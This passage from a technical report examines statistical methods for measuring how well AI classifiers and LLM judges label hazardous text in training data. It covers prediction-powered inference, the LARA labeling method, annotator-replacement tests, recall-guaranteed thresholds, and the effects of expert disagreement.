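The second term removes the model's average error, whatever its cause. Suppose the model flags 6.0% of a corpus, and experts label a random sample of 1,000 documents:

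| | Expert: target | Expert: not a target |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: flagged** | 35 | 25 |
| **Model: passed** | 10 | 930 |

The experts count 45 targets where the model counts 60, a difference of −1.5 percentage points. Applying this correction lowers the estimate from 6.0% to 4.5%.

This corrects the estimate of how much hazardous text the corpus contains, but it doesn't correct any individual label. If the developer uses the model as a filter, it will still wrongly remove 25 of every 1,000 documents and wrongly keep 10.

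Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a 95% confidence interval:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{y-f}$ is the variance of the differences and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the model's labels. With a large corpus, the second term hardly matters, and the example gives 4.5% ± 1.2 points. Using only the 1,000 expert labels would give 4.5% ± 1.3 points. Adding the model's labels therefore reduces the margin of error only as much as about 240 extra expert labels would.

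The gain is small because the model makes 35 errors per 1,000 documents, and only 45 of those documents are targets. For a rare target, the variance of the differences between the model's labels and the experts' is roughly the model's error rate, and the variance of the expert labels is roughly the share of targets. The basic method therefore helps only if the model makes fewer errors than there are targets. If one document in a thousand is a target and the model is wrong about one in a hundred, the interval is about three times as wide as the one from expert labels alone.

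*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels. If those labels are uninformative, the weight falls toward zero and the method uses the expert labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many expert labels a study needs, and warns that planners who treat model labels as expert labels will collect too few expert labels.

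The method makes no assumptions about how the model works, but its basic form requires a random sample from the same kind of documents as the corpus. The model also can't have been trained on the sample's labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that reusing training data makes the model's errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. A developer who has used expert labels to improve a filter therefore needs new labels to test it.

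The usual formula also fails when the sample contains no errors. If experts agree with the filter that all 3,000 passed documents in the sample are harmless, every difference is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though up to 0.1% of the pile could still be targets. The exact limit from the previous calculation is safer here.

### Sending uncertain documents to people

Another way to use a limited number of expert labels is to spend them on the documents about which the model is least certain. Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, propose a method called LARA that does this for test collections:

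1. An LLM gives each document a probability for every relevance grade.
2. A person labels the document with the smallest gap between its two most probable grades. For yes/no labels, this is the one closest to 50%.
3. A simple statistical model learns from the person's labels how to correct the LLM's probabilities. If people call only 40% of the documents relevant where the LLM gave a probability of 90%, the corrected probability moves toward 40%.
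4. The process repeats with the corrected probabilities until the budget runs out. The remaining documents get the most probable grade after correction.

Takehi and colleagues simulated this on old collections by revealing the existing human labels one at a time. The table shows the tau with the ranking from the full set of human labels on TREC-8, where Llama-3.1-70B labeled the documents that people didn't:

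| Method | 678 human labels | 2,713 | 10,854 | 43,415 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only, top-ranked documents first | 0.657 | 0.790 | 0.913 | 0.982 |
| LLM, with people labeling random documents | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.898 |
| LLM, with people labeling uncertain documents | 0.791 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.912 |
| LARA | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.925 | 0.977 |

The LLM's labels alone had a tau of 0.788. With few human labels, most of the improvement came from the correction, which changed the labels of many documents that people hadn't reviewed. Sending uncertain documents to people hardly helped on its own, because each human label fixed only one document's label.

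A better prompt helped about as much as several hundred human labels. With a prompt based on one from Microsoft, the LLM's labels alone had a tau of 0.871. On another collection, TREC Robust 2004, the LLM's labels alone had a tau of 0.948, and LARA raised this only to 0.957 when people labeled one document in 32.

LARA assumes that the human label is correct and that the LLM's probabilities help identify doubtful documents. It may never show a person the errors the LLM makes confidently. If the LLM gives a dangerous text in everyday language a 1% probability of being hazardous, the text will probably pass without review. The documents that people label also aren't a random sample, so they can't be treated as one when estimating recall.

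A filter would also need a different rule for choosing which documents experts review, because LARA treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If missing a hazardous document is $c$ times as bad as deleting a harmless one, the developer should delete any document whose corrected probability of being hazardous is above $1/(1+c)$. For $c = 19$ this threshold is 5%, so experts' time is best spent on documents near 5% rather than 50%.

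### Tests for replacing an annotator

Developers may also want to know whether a model's labels are good enough to take the place of a person's. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether that person or the LLM agrees better with the others.
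3. The researcher calculates how often the LLM does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the LLM.
4. The LLM wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the cost of human labels, and is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

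On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed with at least one prompt. But results differed between parts of the same task. On a set of skin lesion images, all the models passed on questions about color but did poorly on questions about shape. A developer should therefore test a hazard judge on the exact label it will produce.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapt the test to data in which different people labeled different items. They draw three human labels per item, replace one with the LLM's, and check whether agreement stays about the same, by default allowing disagreement to rise by up to 10%. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is probably too high, because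 trying several methods gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

One image dataset had independent correct answers. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Neither test shows that a judge can find rare hazards. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, a random sample of 100 will usually contain none. A judge that called everything harmless would agree with all the experts and pass the original test. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for unbalanced labels, but the sample still has to contain enough hazardous documents. The 0.2 allowance for experts is also generous for safety work. With a large enough sample, the LLM can win its comparison with an expert even if it does at least as well as the expert on 75% of items and the expert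 does at least as well as the LLM on 90%.

### Thresholds with a recall guarantee

If experts can supply a random sample of true targets, the developer can use it to choose a classifier score cutoff that guarantees a minimum recall at a stated confidence level.

The simplest rule is to set the cutoff at the lowest score in the sample, so that the filter catches every sampled target. This gives a recall below $r$ only if all $m$ sampled targets happen to be among the highest-scoring share $r$ of all targets, which has a probability of

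$$r^m$$

If recall is 95%, the chance that automated labeling finds all 59 targets in a sample is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. If it does find all 59, the developer can be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%. The same confidence that recall is at least 99% requires finding all of 299 targets.

The calculation guarantees recall regardless of how good the classifier is, but it doesn't guarantee precision. A bad classifier needs a very low cutoff, so the filter removes a huge amount of harmless text.

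Obtaining a random sample of targets is hard. If one document in a thousand is a target, experts would have to read about 59,000 random documents to find 59. If the sample instead comes from known examples, such as WMDP's papers, or from documents that a keyword search has flagged, the guarantee covers only targets of that kind. It also no longer holds if the developer applies the same cutoff to a new corpus or retrains the classifier.

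Stopping rules without such a guarantee can work well on some collections and fail on others. The Total Recall baseline stopped once the number of non-relevant documents exceeded 1,000 plus half the number of relevant ones. Its recall was 94.5% on the Florida emails, 94.9% on emails from two Illinois governors and 92.7% on a set of tweets. A rule used by the Waterloo team reached 94.9% and 98.6% on the two email collections but only 80.1% on the tweets.

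### When the experts disagree

All these methods measure the filter against expert labels, and experts often disagree about what is dangerous. A confidence interval usually accounts only for sampling error. In the example of 1,000 documents, the corrected estimate was 4.5% ± 1.2 points. If a second expert read the same documents and labeled 80 of them as targets, the estimate would be 8.0%, well outside that interval. A larger sample would narrow the interval around each expert's estimate, but it would not bring the two estimates closer together.

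A sample of passed documents is especially sensitive to small differences between experts. An expert who mislabels one in a thousand harmless documents as hazardous will find about three false targets in 3,000 harmless documents, which suggests that the filter missed 375,000. A second expert can easily check those three documents. Missed targets are harder to notice. If experts recognize only half of the targets they read, finding none in a sample of 3,000 rules out only shares above 0.2% (750,000 documents) instead of 0.1% (375,000). Mixing some known targets into the sample would help measure how many the experts overlook.

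Disagreement among experts also weakens the case for having people label the documents a model is uncertain about, because those are probably often the documents that divide experts. If so, LARA would use its labeling budget where a single human label is least reliable, then use those labels to correct the model's probabilities for all the other documents.

A single wrong label can undermine the recall guarantee. If an expert mistakenly includes a harmless document among the 59 targets and the classifier scores it near zero, the cutoff falls to that score and the filter removes almost everything. The developer can instead collect 93 targets and set the cutoff at the second-lowest score, which gives the same guarantee and tolerates one such mistake. But if the experts disagree about many of the targets, the developer has to decide which experts' targets the guarantee should cover.

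Disagreement among people affects the two replacement tests in opposite ways. In the original test, it makes it harder to tell whether the LLM or the person fits the group better, so the LLM is less likely to pass. In the newer one, the permitted loss of agreement grows as people disagree more. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. The biologists who reviewed the four synthetic biology projects had a kappa of only about 0.05 on which safety measures to recommend, so passing the newer test against their labels would mean very little.

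Majority votes help when experts disagree because of individual mistakes, which seem to explain much of the disagreement in the Total Recall track. They help less when experts use different definitions or accept different amounts of risk. If several experts label the same sample, a developer can calculate the filter's recall separately for each expert, as Grossman and colleagues did.
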